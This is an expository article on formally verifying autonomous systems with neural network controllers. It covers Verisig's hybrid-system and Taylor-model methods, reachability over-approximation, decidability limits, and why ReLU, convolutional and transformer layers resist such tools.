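# Verifying learned components of autonomous systems with tools that accept only smooth, fully connected networks

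## Proving a vehicle with a learned component safe

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property, rather than testing it on many cases and finding no failure. Since the late 2010s, researchers have been extending it to cars, drones and aircraft that rely partly on neural networks, which are functions whose parameters are set by training rather than by an engineer. Software tools called verifiers produce the proofs, and each accepts only certain kinds of network. Most networks that process camera images in vehicles are of kinds that some of the best-known verifiers cannot handle.

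### The car and its loop

The F1/10 car, a model racing car about a tenth of full size, is a convenient example because its whole mathematical description fits in a few lines. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) had one drive down a hallway and around a right-hand corner. A neural network computed the steering angle from the readings of a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams.

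The car itself is the plant, meaning the physical system under control. Its state has four numbers: two coordinates p₁ and p₂ for position, the speed v and the heading θ. At the constant throttle that the team used, with steering angle δ, the state changes as follows (lengths in metres, time in seconds):

- p₁′ = v cos θ and p₂′ = v sin θ
- v′ = 1.633 (2.4 − v), so the speed settles at about 2.4 metres per second
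- θ′ = v tan(δ) / 0.45, where 0.45 is the distance between the axles

The textbook version of this model also has a slip angle, the small difference between the direction the car points and the direction it moves. The team set it to zero because its formula contains an inverse tangent, which most of the available tools do not support. At low speed, this made the model only slightly less accurate.

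The observation model describes what the sensors report in each state. A full LiDAR scan has 1,081 rays over 270 degrees. A ray that hits a wall returns the perpendicular distance to that wall divided by the cosine of the angle between the ray and the perpendicular. The car's position and heading determine which wall each ray hits. Near the corner there are four candidates, so the formula has four cases, and a small turn of the car can move a ray from one case to another. A model like this, which combines differential equations with jumps between discrete modes, is called a hybrid system.

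The controller is the neural network. Ten times a second, it takes in the measured distances and outputs a steering angle between −15 and 15 degrees, which the car holds until the next reading. The car's movement changes the distances the network receives next. In this car, one network turns sensor readings directly into steering angles. Other vehicles have a separate perception network, which turns images into estimates such as "the lane centre is 20 cm to the left", and a controller that uses those estimates.

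The team wanted to prove that the car, starting anywhere in a 20 cm strip in the middle of the hallway, would not come within 0.3 m of either wall for seven seconds, or about seventy steering decisions.

### Layers and activation functions

The networks in question are chains of layers, and each layer computes

h(y) = a(Wy + b).

Here y is the list of numbers coming in, W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of offsets, and a is the activation function, which acts on each entry separately. Training sets W and b; during verification they are fixed and known. The activation function has to be non-linear, since a chain of purely linear layers collapses into a single linear layer. Three choices are common:

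- ReLU: a(z) = max(0, z)
- sigmoid: σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1
- hyperbolic tangent: tanh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z)) / (e^z + e^(−z)), which rises from −1 to 1

Sigmoid and tanh are smooth, meaning they have derivatives of every order at every point. ReLU consists of two straight pieces that meet in a kink at zero, where it has no derivative.

Layers also differ in how they connect inputs to outputs. In a fully connected layer, every output depends on every input through a separate weight, so each entry of W can be set independently. A convolutional layer applies one small filter, say three pixels by three, at every position of an image. It still has the form Wy + b, but most entries of W are zero and the rest repeat the filter's few weights. Convolutional layers suit images because an edge or a wheel looks much the same wherever it appears.

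### Two different things to prove

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, state two problems. Open-loop verification concerns the network h alone. Given a condition ξ on inputs and a condition ψ on outputs, the task is to prove:

for every y, if ξ(y) holds and u = h(y), then ψ(u) holds.

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a toy example in which f(x) = x, the input is within 0.1 of 1, and the claim is that the output is at least 1. The claim is false because x = 0.99 is a counterexample.

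Closed-loop verification concerns the network, the sensors and the plant together. Given a set X₀ of initial states and a safety condition ψ_S on states, the task is to prove:

for every x(0) in X₀ and every time t ≥ 0, ψ_S(x(t)) holds.

For the racing car, t runs only to seven seconds. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the report on a contest for verifiers, gives examples of open-loop and closed-loop properties in its entry on CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich. Classifying images correctly despite noise is an open-loop property, while keeping a car at a safe distance over a period of time is a closed-loop one.

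A proof of the open-loop kind does not give you the closed-loop kind, and the car's own equations show why. Suppose a verifier proves that the network steers right by at least 14 degrees whenever there is a wall less than 1.5 m straight ahead. That sounds like a safety property. But at the maximum angle of 15 degrees the car turns in a circle with a radius of 0.45 / tan 15°, or about 1.7 m. A car that drives straight at a wall from 1.5 m away will hit it, with the network obeying the proven rule all the way. Nothing in the open-loop statement mentions the turning circle. It also leaves out how the car came to be facing a wall at 1.5 m, which depends on the commands that the same network gave earlier. (The converse fails as well. A network can break an open-loop rule on inputs that the car never meets, and the car is none the worse for it.)

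A well-known case in aviation is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype compressed a huge lookup table into 45 small ReLU networks, which became a popular test for verifiers. These tests were nearly always open-loop, checking properties such as "if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, command a turn". In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the closed-loop system under generous assumptions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each command instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They searched backwards from collision states on a version of the system with rounded inputs, then replayed the resulting scenarios on the original networks. It usually took less than a minute to find a starting state from which the original system ended in a near mid-air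 collision. In one scenario, the system turned the aircraft back into the intruder's path when it was already moving clear.

Simulation would have been a poor substitute for the backward search. Bak and Tran simulated random encounters in batches of 1.5 million. Batches with both aircraft at the same altitude averaged about 17 collisions, but those with the aircraft converging vertically averaged 0.07, so most had none. Across 150 million runs, the highest own-aircraft speed in a collision of the second kind was 343 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 964.

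### Reachable sets, and what a failed proof means

A car can start from infinitely many points in a 20 cm strip, so nobody can check them one by one. Closed-loop verifiers mostly work with sets of states instead. The reachable set at time t contains every state the system can be in at time t from a start in X₀. The system is safe up to the time limit if no reachable set up to then contains an unsafe state.

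Reachable sets can rarely be computed exactly for a system like the car. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes reachability analysis as computing approximate sets. A safety proof needs an over-approximation, which is a set that contains every reachable state and possibly others. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, then neither does the true reachable set.

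Soundness and completeness describe how far to trust a verifier's answer. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey of open-loop methods, allows three answers: holds, violated and unknown. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "holds". It is complete if it never returns "unknown" and the property fails whenever it returns "violated". A method based on over-approximation is sound but usually not complete. When the computed set contains an unsafe state, that state may lie in the true reachable set or only in the excess around it, and you cannot tell which from the computed set alone.

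So it takes a concrete run, not just a failed proof, to show that a system is unsafe. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) give an example in *Verisig*, the paper that introduced the tool of that name. They used Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. They wanted to prove that the car would always score at least 90 points from any start between −0.6 and −0.4, and they split that range into thirteen pieces. The proof succeeded for twelve pieces and failed for the one from −0.6 to −0.59. That failure left the claim undecided until they ran the car from exactly −0.6 and it scored 88, which refuted the claim. If every run they tried from that piece had scored at least 90, the claim would have remained undecided.

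No tool can give a definite, correct answer for every system. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, proved that no algorithm decides the closed-loop problem for all ReLU controllers, even when the plant only passes the network's output back as its next input. In their construction, a network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers carries out one instruction of a simple computer on each trip around the loop. Deciding whether the system ever reaches a certain state then amounts to deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no algorithm can do. For a single pass through a ReLU network, with linear conditions on inputs and outputs, the reachability problem is NP-complete, so an algorithm exists but can take very long in the worst case. The undecidability proof requires unlimited running time, so it does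 not apply to a seven-second horizon. For a plant as non-linear as the car, though, the practical tools still use over-approximation.

### How the excess grows

Over-approximation is a problem in a loop because each step starts with the excess from the step before. A simplified car model shows the effect. Let x be the car's distance in centimetres from the centre line of the hallway, let the network be a single weight, u = −0.5x, and let the plant be x_new = x + u. Each step halves the distance, so a car that starts within 10 cm of the centre line only gets closer to it.

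Now bound the same loop with interval arithmetic, treating the network and the plant one after the other. If x lies between −10 and 10, then u lies between −5 and 5. The sum of a number in the first range and a number in the second lies between −15 and 15. Repeating this gives:

| Step | True range (cm) | Computed range (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±10 | ±10 |
| 1 | ±5 | ±15 |
| 2 | ±2.5 | ±22.5 |
| 3 | ±1.3 | ±33.8 |
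| 4 | ±0.6 | ±50.6 |

Each computed range is sound because it contains the true one. But by the fourth step, this method cannot prove that the car stays within 50 cm of the centre line, even though it does so by a wide margin. The error comes from ignoring that u depends on x. The value 15 combines a car at the far right with the command that the network gives to a car at the far left. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) shows the same problem in a linear system, where bounding the controller and plant separately fails to capture that the loop is stable. The growth of the computed ranges is called the wrapping effect, and according to *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023), it can compound significantly in a closed loop.

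One remedy is to keep the connection between x and u. Simplifying the step x − 0.5x to 0.5x before putting in the interval gives ±5, which is exact. *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy* (2023) shows that two algebraically equal ways of writing a function can produce different interval bounds. A network of a hundred neurons is too complex to simplify by hand, so the better verifiers carry formulas through the loop along with the intervals.

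The other remedy is to cut the initial set into pieces, bound each piece separately and take the union. With four pieces of 5 cm each, the first step of the example gives ±7.5 instead of ±15. This works on almost anything, but the verifier has to repeat the whole computation for every piece. For the racing car, Ivanov and colleagues cut the 20 cm strip into pieces of half a centimetre or less. They warn in the 2020 article that if the pieces are too large, the uncertainty can grow until the tool cannot verify a true property.

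### Which networks Verisig accepts

In principle, all of this applies to any network, but Verisig "can only handle NNs with smooth activation functions", as Ivanov and colleagues wrote in the 2019 racing-car study. By this they meant sigmoid and tanh. Verisig has this restriction because it works by turning the network into a hybrid system. Every network in the study therefore has tanh activations.

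The racing car team also used only fully connected layers, for a practical reason. The original Verisig paper had claimed that the technique applies to convolutional networks too, and the team acknowledged that such networks are easier to train on high-dimensional inputs such as a LiDAR scan. But a verifier would first have to unroll each convolutional layer into a fully connected one with many neurons, which made these networks too hard for existing tools to verify.

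## Why the verifier needs smooth activation functions

When Verisig appeared in 2018, most existing neural network verifiers worked on ReLU networks. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so a verifier can describe it with linear constraints and pass these to an efficient general-purpose solver. Linear constraints cannot express the racing car's plant, however, because its equations contain cos θ and tan δ. According to Ivanov and colleagues, such solvers could represent a plant only in special cases, such as discrete-time linear systems. You could train a second ReLU network to imitate the car, but it is unclear how a proof about the imitation would carry over to the car.

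Flow*, one of the existing tools for nonlinear plants, computes over-approximations of the reachable sets of hybrid systems, but it could not accept a neural network. Verisig converts the network into a hybrid system so that Flow* can analyze the network and plant as one system. This conversion requires smooth activation functions.

### A neuron as a differential equation

The derivative of the sigmoid is a simple function of the sigmoid itself:

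dσ/dx = σ(x) (1 − σ(x)).

This looks like an equation of motion, except that the derivative is with respect to the neuron's input x and not with respect to time. Ivanov and colleagues therefore added an artificial time t, which runs from 0 to 1, and defined

g(t, x) = σ(tx).

At t = 0 this equals 0.5 for every x. At t = 1 it equals σ(x), the value the neuron should output. In between, the chain rule gives

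∂g/∂t = x · g · (1 − g).

For a fixed input, the right-hand side is a quadratic polynomial in g. For a neuron with input 2, following the equation from g = 0.5 for one unit of artificial time gives σ(2) ≈ 0.88. The method is useful when x is known only to lie in some interval, because the reachable set of g at t = 1 is then exactly the set of values the neuron can output, and Flow* is built to bound reachable sets of differential equations. The same method works for tanh, whose derivative is 1 − tanh²(x), with the equation ∂g/∂t = x (1 − g²) and a starting value of 0.

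A whole layer becomes one mode of the hybrid system. Each neuron needs two variables. One, x_J, holds the weighted sum coming into the neuron and stays constant while the mode lasts. The other, x_P, follows the differential equation:

x_P′ = x_J · x_P · (1 − x_P) and x_J′ = 0.

When the artificial clock reaches 1, the x_P variables hold the layer's outputs, and the system jumps to the next mode. The jump multiplies these outputs by the next layer's weights, adds the offsets, stores the sums in x_J, and resets x_P to 0.5 and the clock to 0. An extra mode of zero duration at the start loads the inputs, and the last mode computes the linear output layer.

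A network of L layers with N neurons in each hidden layer thus becomes a hybrid system with L + 1 modes and 2N continuous states, plus the clock and the output u. Every layer reuses the same states, so their number depends on the network's width, not its depth. The racing car's controller has 64 neurons in each hidden layer, which gives 128 of these states, compared with four for the car.

The original paper has an example small enough to check by hand. Two inputs, y₁ between 2 and 3 and y₂ between 1 and 2, go into

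u = 3σ(0.3y₁ + 0.2y₂ + 0.1) + 5σ(0.1y₁ + 0.5y₂ + 0.2).

All the weights are positive and the sigmoid is increasing, so u is smallest when both inputs are smallest and largest when both are largest. Its range is therefore about 5.69 to 6.49. The three-mode hybrid system has exactly the same reachable set for u, so the translation adds no error. Any excess comes from the way Flow* computes the sets.

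The network is then easy to join to the plant. The combined system spends a tenth of a second in the plant's mode, passes through the network's modes, and returns to the plant's mode with a new steering angle. An artificial clock runs only in the network's modes, and physical time stops there, which amounts to assuming that the network computes its answer instantly. Ivanov and colleagues point out in the 2020 article that a model with a computing delay would also have to hold the old steering command during the delay.

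### From integration to Taylor models

Flow* represents sets with Taylor models. A Taylor model of a function f over a domain D is a polynomial p and an interval I such that f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in D. In the toy loop with u = −0.5x, the Taylor model of u is the polynomial −0.5x with the interval [0, 0]. Adding x gives 0.5x, which captures the cancellation that plain interval arithmetic missed.

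Following the artificial equation for every neuron at every control step takes a long time. The 2020 version of Verisig leaves it out and computes a Taylor model of each neuron directly, from Taylor's theorem. If f has k + 1 derivatives, then

f(x) = f(a) + f′(a)(x − a) + … + f⁽ᵏ⁾(a)(x − a)ᵏ/k! + R(x),

and the error R(x) is at most M|x − a|ᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1)!, where M is the largest absolute value of the next derivative, f⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾, between a and x. The procedure for one layer has four steps:

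1. Apply the layer's weights and offsets to the incoming Taylor models.
2. Bound each resulting sum by an interval.
3. Expand the activation function around the midpoint of that interval, and bound the error with Taylor's theorem.
4. Substitute the Taylor models from step 1 into the polynomials from step 3.

Step 2 uses the interval only to find the error bound. The formula still relates the neuron's output to the initial state after the layer.

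The article works through one neuron, σ(0.2y + 0.1), where y is a measurement that depends on two state variables. The Taylor model of y has an error interval of ±0.01, and its total range is −0.03 to 0.884. The input to the sigmoid therefore lies between 0.094 and about 0.277. A second-order expansion around the midpoint, 0.185, has an error below 0.00002. The error already in y, scaled by the weight 0.2 and the sigmoid's slope of about 0.25, contributes roughly 0.0005. Nearly all of the uncertainty here therefore comes from earlier steps rather than from the expansion.

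The new version ran about ten times faster on most of the benchmarks. Most pieces of the Mountain Car problem took half a minute instead of more than ten minutes. In a cruise-control problem, where a car must keep its distance after the car ahead brakes, the time per piece fell from over nine hours to about 25 minutes. For the racing car, where some pieces had taken more than a day, it fell to less than an hour. The gain was smaller for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, because Flow* spent more of its time on the plant, which both versions handle the same way.

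Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues targeted the inherited error in the next version, *Verisig 2.0* (2021), and traced much of the error's growth to a multiplication. When a Taylor model goes through a curved function, the tool multiplies its error interval by the range of its polynomial, and it bounds that range by a box with sides parallel to the axes. If the true set is long, thin and diagonal, most of the box is empty. Preconditioning, a technique from older work on hybrid systems, first turns the set to line up with the axes. It writes the linear part of the Taylor models as a matrix M and factors it as M = QR, where Q is a rotation (possibly with a reflection) and R is triangular. The tool expands the neurons on Q alone and substitutes the rest afterwards.

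Over long horizons, the error interval can still grow large. When it is wider than one millionth and makes up more than 1% of the total range, Verisig 2.0 uses shrink wrapping, which replaces the Taylor model with a slightly larger one that has no error interval. This enlarges the set once, but from then on the tool propagates the whole set as a formula. The tool can also process the neurons of a layer in parallel, since none of them depends on the others.

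The team tested 17 combinations of benchmark and network. Verisig 2.0 verified 16 of them, and the previous version verified 11. The paper highlights speed-ups of up to 21 times over the previous version and up to 268 times over ReachNN*, a tool that fits polynomials to samples of the network's output, but both were measured on 40 processor cores. On a single core, they fall to about 5 and 161 times. On the small Mountain Car network, Verisig 2.0 was slower, taking 48 seconds with 40 cores, against 33 for the previous version.

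For the racing car, Ivanov and colleagues report that the time fell from 52,021 seconds to 3,654 on one core. The baseline is hard to reconcile with the 2020 article, which reported less than an hour for a piece of the same size and a network of the same shape, so I would not put much weight on that ratio.

### Sigmoids cut into straight pieces

The obvious alternative to this approach is to bound each sigmoid from above and below with piecewise linear functions, so that the verifier can still use the solvers for piecewise linear networks. The verifier gives the network to a solver for mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs), which are optimisation problems with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each piece of each sigmoid needs one variable that is either 0 or 1. Ivanov and colleagues built such a verifier with roughly 100 pieces per sigmoid, which kept the error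 per sigmoid at about 0.0001, and compared it with Verisig on networks without a plant.

In the 2018 comparison, the MILP method was faster on small networks and on large networks with few layers. Its running time rose exponentially with depth, though, while Verisig's rose in proportion to the number of layers, because Verisig repeats the same computation in each mode. The MILP times were also erratic: one network with nine layers took much less time than one with eight. The 2020 comparison added the Taylor-model version:

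| What the team varied | Networks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 2 to 10 layers of 16 to 128 neurons | MILP about level with Taylor-model Verisig on small networks; on large ones, eventually slower than even the original Verisig |
| Width | 2 layers of 100 to 1,000 neurons | Every method slowed down more than proportionally; Taylor-model Verisig was generally faster and more predictable |
| Size of the input set | 2 layers of 16 or 128 neurons | About level at 16 neurons; at 128, MILP slowed sharply as the set grew, while Verisig hardly changed |
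| Number of inputs | Cruise control: 5 inputs, 3 layers of 20 neurons | MILP took over an hour in most cases, and the team stopped some after 24 hours |

The cruise-control result comes from the dependence between inputs. Two of the five inputs are constants, but the other three depend on the positions and speeds of the two cars, so they vary together. Taylor models keep this relationship, but the MILP method lost it, as in the toy loop, because it received a separate interval for each input.

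The team wrote the MILP verifier itself, and its error figures for the two methods are not fully comparable. Verisig's error is the width of the error interval, while the MILP method's is the distance from a sampled estimate of the true range. The comparison also provides little evidence about ReLU networks, where a MILP needs only two pieces per neuron and has no approximation error.

### What goes wrong at a kink

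Suppose a neuron's input lies somewhere between −0.5 and 0.5. The first-order Taylor expansion of the sigmoid around zero is 0.5 + 0.25x. The second derivative of the sigmoid stays below 0.058 in absolute value on this interval, so Taylor's theorem bounds the error by 0.058 × 0.5² / 2, or about 0.007. (The true worst error is smaller still, about 0.0025.)

The theorem gives no bound for ReLU on the same interval, because ReLU has no derivative at zero. Derivatives at other points do not help. At −0.1 every derivative is zero, so an expansion around that point predicts an output of 0 everywhere, which is correct only for inputs up to zero. An expansion around 0.1 predicts x everywhere, which is correct only for inputs of zero or more. The kink at zero cannot be detected from the derivatives at either point.

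You can still enclose ReLU without Taylor's theorem. The straight line joining its values at −0.5 and 0.5 is 0.5x + 0.25. Between these points the line lies above ReLU, and the gap is largest at zero, where it is 0.25. Moving the line down by half that gap gives 0.5x + 0.125 with an error of ±0.125, and no straight line does better. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) extends this construction to polynomials of higher degree in one of the later tools that accept ReLU in closed loop.

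ReLU's error of 0.125 is about 17 times the Taylor bound for the sigmoid, and the gap grows with the degree of the polynomial. With a cubic polynomial, the sigmoid's error on this interval falls below 0.0001, while the construction of Wang and colleagues still leaves an error of ±0.0625 for ReLU. ReLU is exactly linear when the neuron's input stays on one side of zero, so its error comes only from neurons whose input range contains zero. Splitting the initial set into smaller pieces reduces the number of these neurons.

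The kink causes a different problem for the original encoding. With ReLU, the artificial-time trick gives g(t, x) = ReLU(tx), whose derivative with respect to t is x if x is positive and 0 if it is negative. A hybrid system can express this only as two modes with a switch between them, so each neuron whose input could have either sign may double the number of cases. Twenty such neurons in one pass through the network could give about a million cases, and the next control step starts from all of those that can occur.

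Ivanov and colleagues encountered this kind of branching in the quadrotor problem, even though the network had tanh activations. The network's outputs selected one of eight commands, so whenever the computed set allowed more than one command, the tool had to follow each of them. The number of paths could grow exponentially over the 30 control steps. The original Verisig needed between 11 and 59 minutes for each of the 16 pieces of the initial set, and the team attributed the difficulty to the discrete commands rather than to the larger number of state variables.

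ReLU networks can therefore be modeled as hybrid systems in principle, but the method loses its main advantages on them. In the 2020 article, Ivanov and colleagues left ReLU to future work and suggested replacing it with a smooth function of similar shape, such as Swish, and then using Taylor models. A proof about the smoothed network would apply to the original only when combined with a bound on the difference between the two.

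### Whether an algorithm can always decide

Smooth activation functions suit Verisig well, but judging by known results, they make a network harder to verify on its own than ReLUs do. For ReLU networks with linear conditions, a MILP solver can in principle settle any question exactly. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for sigmoid networks, because the sigmoid contains an exponential function.

Ivanov and colleagues proved that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer. The proof removes the exponentials by substitution. It needs whole-number weights, but rescaling the inputs can turn fractional weights into whole numbers. A term such as e^(−3y) then becomes z³, where z = e^(−y). Each neuron becomes a ratio of polynomials, and Alfred Tarski's procedure can decide any statement about real numbers built from polynomials. The proof also requires that the inputs lie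 in intervals and that e raised to each offset, and to each suitably rescaled interval endpoint, is a rational number.

A trained network with non-zero offsets does not meet that last condition, because a computer stores offsets as rational numbers, and e to a non-zero rational power is never rational. The team replies that arbitrarily small changes to the parameters and the intervals are enough to satisfy the condition. But if the offsets change, the theorem applies only to a network very close to the trained one.

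The substitution fails with a second hidden layer because the outputs of the first layer end up inside new exponentials. Ivanov and colleagues showed that the problem is then a statement about real numbers with addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Tarski asked whether an algorithm can decide all such statements, and the question has been open since the 1950s. The answer is yes if Schanuel's conjecture is true. This conjecture is an unproved claim in number theory about algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials.

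In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) considered networks that may mix ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU. They proved that verifying these networks is decidable if and only if Tarski's problem has a positive answer, so no cleverer encoding can avoid the problem for this class. Networks with sigmoid alone form a smaller class, and the equivalence does not by itself rule out an easier method for them. However, Isac and colleagues knew of no algorithm that is certain to finish with a correct answer for smooth networks.

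If a small tolerance is allowed, verifying smooth networks is decidable without assuming answers to open problems, but it is still hard, even with narrow layers. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies this problem with a margin δ. The verifier must answer yes if some allowed input leads to an output within δ of a target region, and no if every output is more than 2δ away. Either answer is acceptable in between. The paper proves this problem NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh, Swish and nearly every other common activation function, even if no layer has more than six neurons. For ReLU networks, the exact problem is already NP-complete with four neurons per layer.

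Bournez and colleagues also considered a very simple closed loop, in which a ReLU network of width four receives its own output as its next input. If the number of steps is limited, the difficulty of verification depends on how large the limit can be relative to the length of the problem's description. The problem is NP-complete if the limit is written in unary, with one mark per step. Writing the limit in binary lets a short description specify an enormous number of steps, which makes the problem NEXP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case quickly. With no limit, the problem is undecidable, as Schilling and Zimmermann had found for their own construction.

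These are worst cases, built from networks that simulate computers, and trained controllers may well be easier to verify. They are also consistent with Verisig's running time, which grows only in proportion to depth, because Verisig can return "unknown". On a hard network, it can finish in that time with a reachable set too large to prove anything.

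## Why convolutional and other perception layers are left out

Verisig's theory does not rule out convolutional networks. In 2018, Ivanov and colleagues claimed that the technique extends to them, as well as to residual networks, which have connections that skip layers, and recurrent networks, which have a memory. They repeated the claim in 2020 but listed convolutional networks as future work. The 2021 Verisig 2.0 paper defines the controller as a fully connected network with sigmoid or tanh activations. Every network they tested in these papers fits that definition.

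The claim is correct as mathematics. The obstacle is mostly size, although some other layers in perception networks cause problems of their own.

### A convolution written out as a matrix

Take a row of four pixels, y₁ to y₄, and a filter with two weights, p and q. Sliding the filter along the row gives three outputs: py₁ + qy₂, py₂ + qy₃ and py₃ + qy₄. The same calculation as a matrix acting on the four pixels is

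```
p  q  0  0
0  p  q  0
0  0  p  q
```

Unrolling a convolutional layer turns it into an ordinary weight matrix W, so a verifier that accepts any W accepts the unrolled layer. The racing-car team avoided convolutional layers because they require this unrolling.

Writing a realistic convolutional layer as a fully connected one requires a very large matrix. Suppose a layer applies 16 filters of 3×3 pixels to a colour image of 32×32 pixels. Each filter covers three colours, so it has 27 weights and one offset, and the layer has 16 × 28 = 448 parameters. If zeros pad the edges of the image, each filter gives one output per pixel, which makes 32 × 32 × 16 = 16,384 outputs. The image has 3,072 input values, so the matrix has 16,384 × 3,072 entries, or about 50 million.

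More than 99% of those entries are zero, so a program can save memory by storing only the nonzero ones. This doesn't reduce the number of outputs, and the verifier has to track each output as a neuron. The original Verisig uses two states per neuron, so this layer needs 32,768 states. Ivanov and colleagues chose Flow* because it works well with a few hundred states.

The numbers for camera frames are much larger, although the layer still has only 448 parameters:

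| Image (colour) | Input values | Outputs of the layer | Entries in the unrolled matrix | States in Verisig's encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 3,072 | 16,384 | 50 million | 32,768 |
| 512×512 | 786,432 | 4.2 million | 3.3 trillion | 8.4 million |
| 1920×1080 | 6.2 million | 33 million | 206 trillion | 66 million |

The later versions of Verisig no longer use differential equations, but they still compute a Taylor model for every neuron. A quadratic Taylor model in n independent variables has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 terms. If the whole image depends only on the four state variables of a car, that is a manageable 15 terms per neuron. But this requires a formula for every pixel as a function of the car's position, speed and heading, which is far harder to write for a camera than for a LiDAR in an empty hallway. If all 3,072 input values can vary independently, as they do under camera noise,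 each neuron needs about 4.7 million terms and the layer about 77 billion.

Wide layers also take much longer to verify. For Verisig 2.0, Ivanov and colleagues verified two networks on the Mountain Car problem, one with two hidden layers of 16 neurons and the other with two of 200. On one core, the first took 52 seconds and the second 4,311, or 83 times as long for 12.5 times the width. Even the wider network had only two inputs. Nine of the ten benchmarks in that paper had six inputs or fewer, and the other, a racing car, had 21.

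Verisig handles deep networks better than wide ones. PRECISE (2019), the Pennsylvania research centre where the team worked, described networks with tens of layers and hundreds of neurons per layer when it announced the first public release. Image networks are widest near the input, where the image is still at full resolution. The widest layers in the 2020 tests had 1,000 neurons. A layer with the 16 filters would be about that wide only if the image were shrunk to 8×8 pixels.

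A verifier can handle convolutions without unrolling them. Bak's *nnenum* passes sets of images directly through convolutional layers, but it analyses ReLU networks in isolation. In 2019, Ivanov and colleagues called closed-loop verification at that scale an open problem, partly because the plant adds further difficulties.

### What else a perception network contains

Modern perception networks also use operations other than convolution. For each of these, it matters whether the operation is smooth and whether it is affine, meaning it has the form Wy + b with fixed W and b. Affine operations are easy to handle because they add no approximation error beyond rounding.

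| Operation | What it computes | Smooth? | Affine once trained? | Obstacle for Verisig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | No | No | Taylor's theorem gives no bound if the input range contains zero |
| Max pooling | The largest value in a small window, often 2×2 | No | No | Any of the four values may be the largest |
| Batch normalisation | Shifts and scales values by constants | Yes | Yes | None; it merges with the layer before it |
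| Residual connection | Adds a block's input to its output, y + F(y) | Yes | Yes, for the addition itself | Extra states to carry y past the block |
| SiLU and GELU | zσ(z), and zΦ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution | Yes | No | None in principle; Verisig has error bounds only for sigmoid and tanh |
| Layer normalisation | Subtracts the mean of the current values and divides by their spread | Yes | No | Division by a quantity that may be close to zero |
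| Attention with softmax | A weighted average over many positions, with weights that depend on the input | Yes | No | Products of uncertain quantities, and a weight for every pair of positions |
| Non-maximum suppression | Keeps the detection with the highest score, drops those that overlap it, and repeats | No, its output jumps | No | Many possible orders and outcomes |

Batch normalisation looks complicated during training, when its constants depend on the current batch of images. Afterwards it computes γ(z − μ)/√(v + ε) + β, where everything except z is a fixed number. That is a straight line in z, so a verifier can multiply it into the weights and offsets of the preceding convolution before it starts. (If a ReLU comes first, it merges with the next layer instead.)

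Residual connections are almost as easy. In Verisig's hybrid system, each jump to a new layer overwrites the previous layer's outputs, so a connection that skips layers needs extra states to hold the old values until the network adds them back. The verifier must also account for y and F(y) depending on the same input, or its result will have the same error as in the toy loop.

Max pooling is as hard to verify as ReLU. It can be written in terms of ReLU, because max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), and three such steps give the largest of four values. It also adds many cases to check, since pooling the example layer's 16,384 outputs in 2×2 windows creates 4,096 windows, each with up to four cases.

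SiLU and GELU are smooth replacements for ReLU. SiLU is the usual form of Swish, which Ivanov and colleagues suggested as a substitute for ReLU. It fits their original encoding because the hybrid system already has one variable, x_J, for the neuron's input z and another, x_P, that ends up at σ(z). The neuron's output is then x_J · x_P, a single multiplication at the jump.

GELU needs one more variable. Let g = Φ(tx) and let r be the height of the normal curve at tx. Then

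g′ = x · r and r′ = −t · x² · r,

starting from g = 0.5 and r = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. The right-hand sides are polynomials again, so Flow* could in principle follow these equations as it follows those for the sigmoid. At t = 1, multiplying g by x gives the GELU output. A small fully connected network with GELU activations should therefore need only a modest extension of the tool.

Non-maximum suppression is the furthest from anything Verisig handles. An object detector typically proposes many overlapping boxes for one pedestrian, and this step reduces them to one. A tiny change in the scores can swap the order of two boxes, and a tiny change in their overlap can determine whether a box is kept. If the verifier cannot rank ten overlapping boxes, there are 3,628,800 possible orders. Many of those orders lead to the same result, but the verifier has to prove that. The quadrotor's eight discrete commands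 caused the same kind of branching on a far smaller scale.

### A smooth network that is still out of reach

Transformers show that the activation function is not the only obstacle to using Verisig. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers. It then alternates between attention, which mixes information from different patches, and a small fully connected network applied to each patch. With GELU as the activation function, all of these operations have derivatives of every order, so the whole network is smooth.

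Layer normalisation shows how little that can be worth. Take a layer with just two values, each known to lie between 0.9 and 1.1. The mean of the two can differ from either value by at most 0.1. If c is the difference between the first value and the mean, the layer turns the first value into

c / √(c² + ε),

where ε is a small constant, often 0.00001, that prevents division by zero. The result always lies between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic treats the top and the bottom of the fraction separately. It combines the largest c, 0.1, with the smallest denominator, √0.00001 ≈ 0.003, and arrives at a range of about ±32.

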